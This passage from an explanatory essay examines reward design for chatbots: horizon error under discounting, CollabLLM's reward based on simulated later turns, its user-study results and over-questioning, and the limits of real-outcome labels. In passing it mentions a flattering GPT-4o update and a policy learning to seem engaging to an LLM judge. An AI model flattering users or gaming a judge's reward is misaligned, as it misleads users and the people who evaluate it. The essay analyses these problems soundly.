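Here γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, stopping after 10 steps can leave an error of up to 3.1, compared with 0.05 after 50 steps. For the tenant, nearly all the harm comes at the end, when another year's rent comes due, so a simulation that stopped after the tenant thanked the chatbot would miss it.

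A simulated judge gave all the training labels, so the human study tested the finished chatbots but not whether people would give equally useful labels in hindsight. The shop also had one stated requirement and a clear test of success. It would be much harder for a simulator to predict whether a story will still please someone next month.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

An answer can also be unhelpful because it finishes a task that the user hadn't fully described. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each answer according to how the conversation is likely to continue. A language model plays a user with a hidden goal and produces several possible continuations, which the researchers score and average:

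reward for an answer = average of (task success + engagement − length penalty)

Task success might mean that the final code passes its tests. An LLM judge scores engagement, and the length penalty covers everything the user has to read and write. Simulating two further turns gave a good balance between results and the amount of computation needed.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model writes one immediately and adds steps the user didn't request, such as deleting common words. CollabLLM first asks about the user's preferences. A judge that scores only the immediate reply for helpfulness gives the complete-looking code a higher score, although the code is wrong. The reward based on later turns is higher for the questions, which lead to code that passes every test.

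Wu and colleagues tested the method on 201 people who wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Compared with the original Llama model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People also finished 15.6% faster with CollabLLM than with the same Llama model instructed to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. Participants rated their own documents as soon as they had finished, so the ratings show that they liked the process and the result, but not whether readers enjoyed the blog posts.

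CollabLLM asks needless questions too. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. If a needless question is as annoying as a failure to ask a needed one, CollabLLM makes fewer mistakes than the original model only when at least a third of questions are ambiguous. Some participants also complained that it made them repeat information they had already given.

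With this method, training no longer judges each answer in isolation, so it could penalise a phrase that becomes tiresome within one conversation. But it can't detect a phrase that appears only once per conversation, even if it appears in a million of them. Part of the reward is an LLM judge's rating of how engaging the exchange was, so the policy is also trained to seem engaging to that judge.

### Waiting for the real outcome

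Labels based on an answer's real consequences wouldn't depend on a simulator. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button doesn't provide such labels, because people can press it before acting on an answer, as they presumably did with the flattering GPT-4o update. A useful label for the lease explanation might arrive ten months later, after the developer has replaced the model that wrote it.

Outcomes are also noisy. Suppose 10% of tenants miss the deadline after reading one version of the explanation, and 5% after reading another. A developer would have to follow about 430 tenants for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. A rater who had the lease could find the omission in a few minutes. Outcome data would therefore be more useful for effects that no reader can see in the text, such as whether an explanation prompts people to send the letter.

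The developer would also need permission to ask what happened. Tenants may not want to tell the developer about a dispute with their landlord, and those who lost a year's rent may be more likely to reply than those who left without trouble. Even a complete record wouldn't show whether a tenant missed the deadline because of the explanation, a lost letter or a change of plans, unless the developer had assigned the versions at random.
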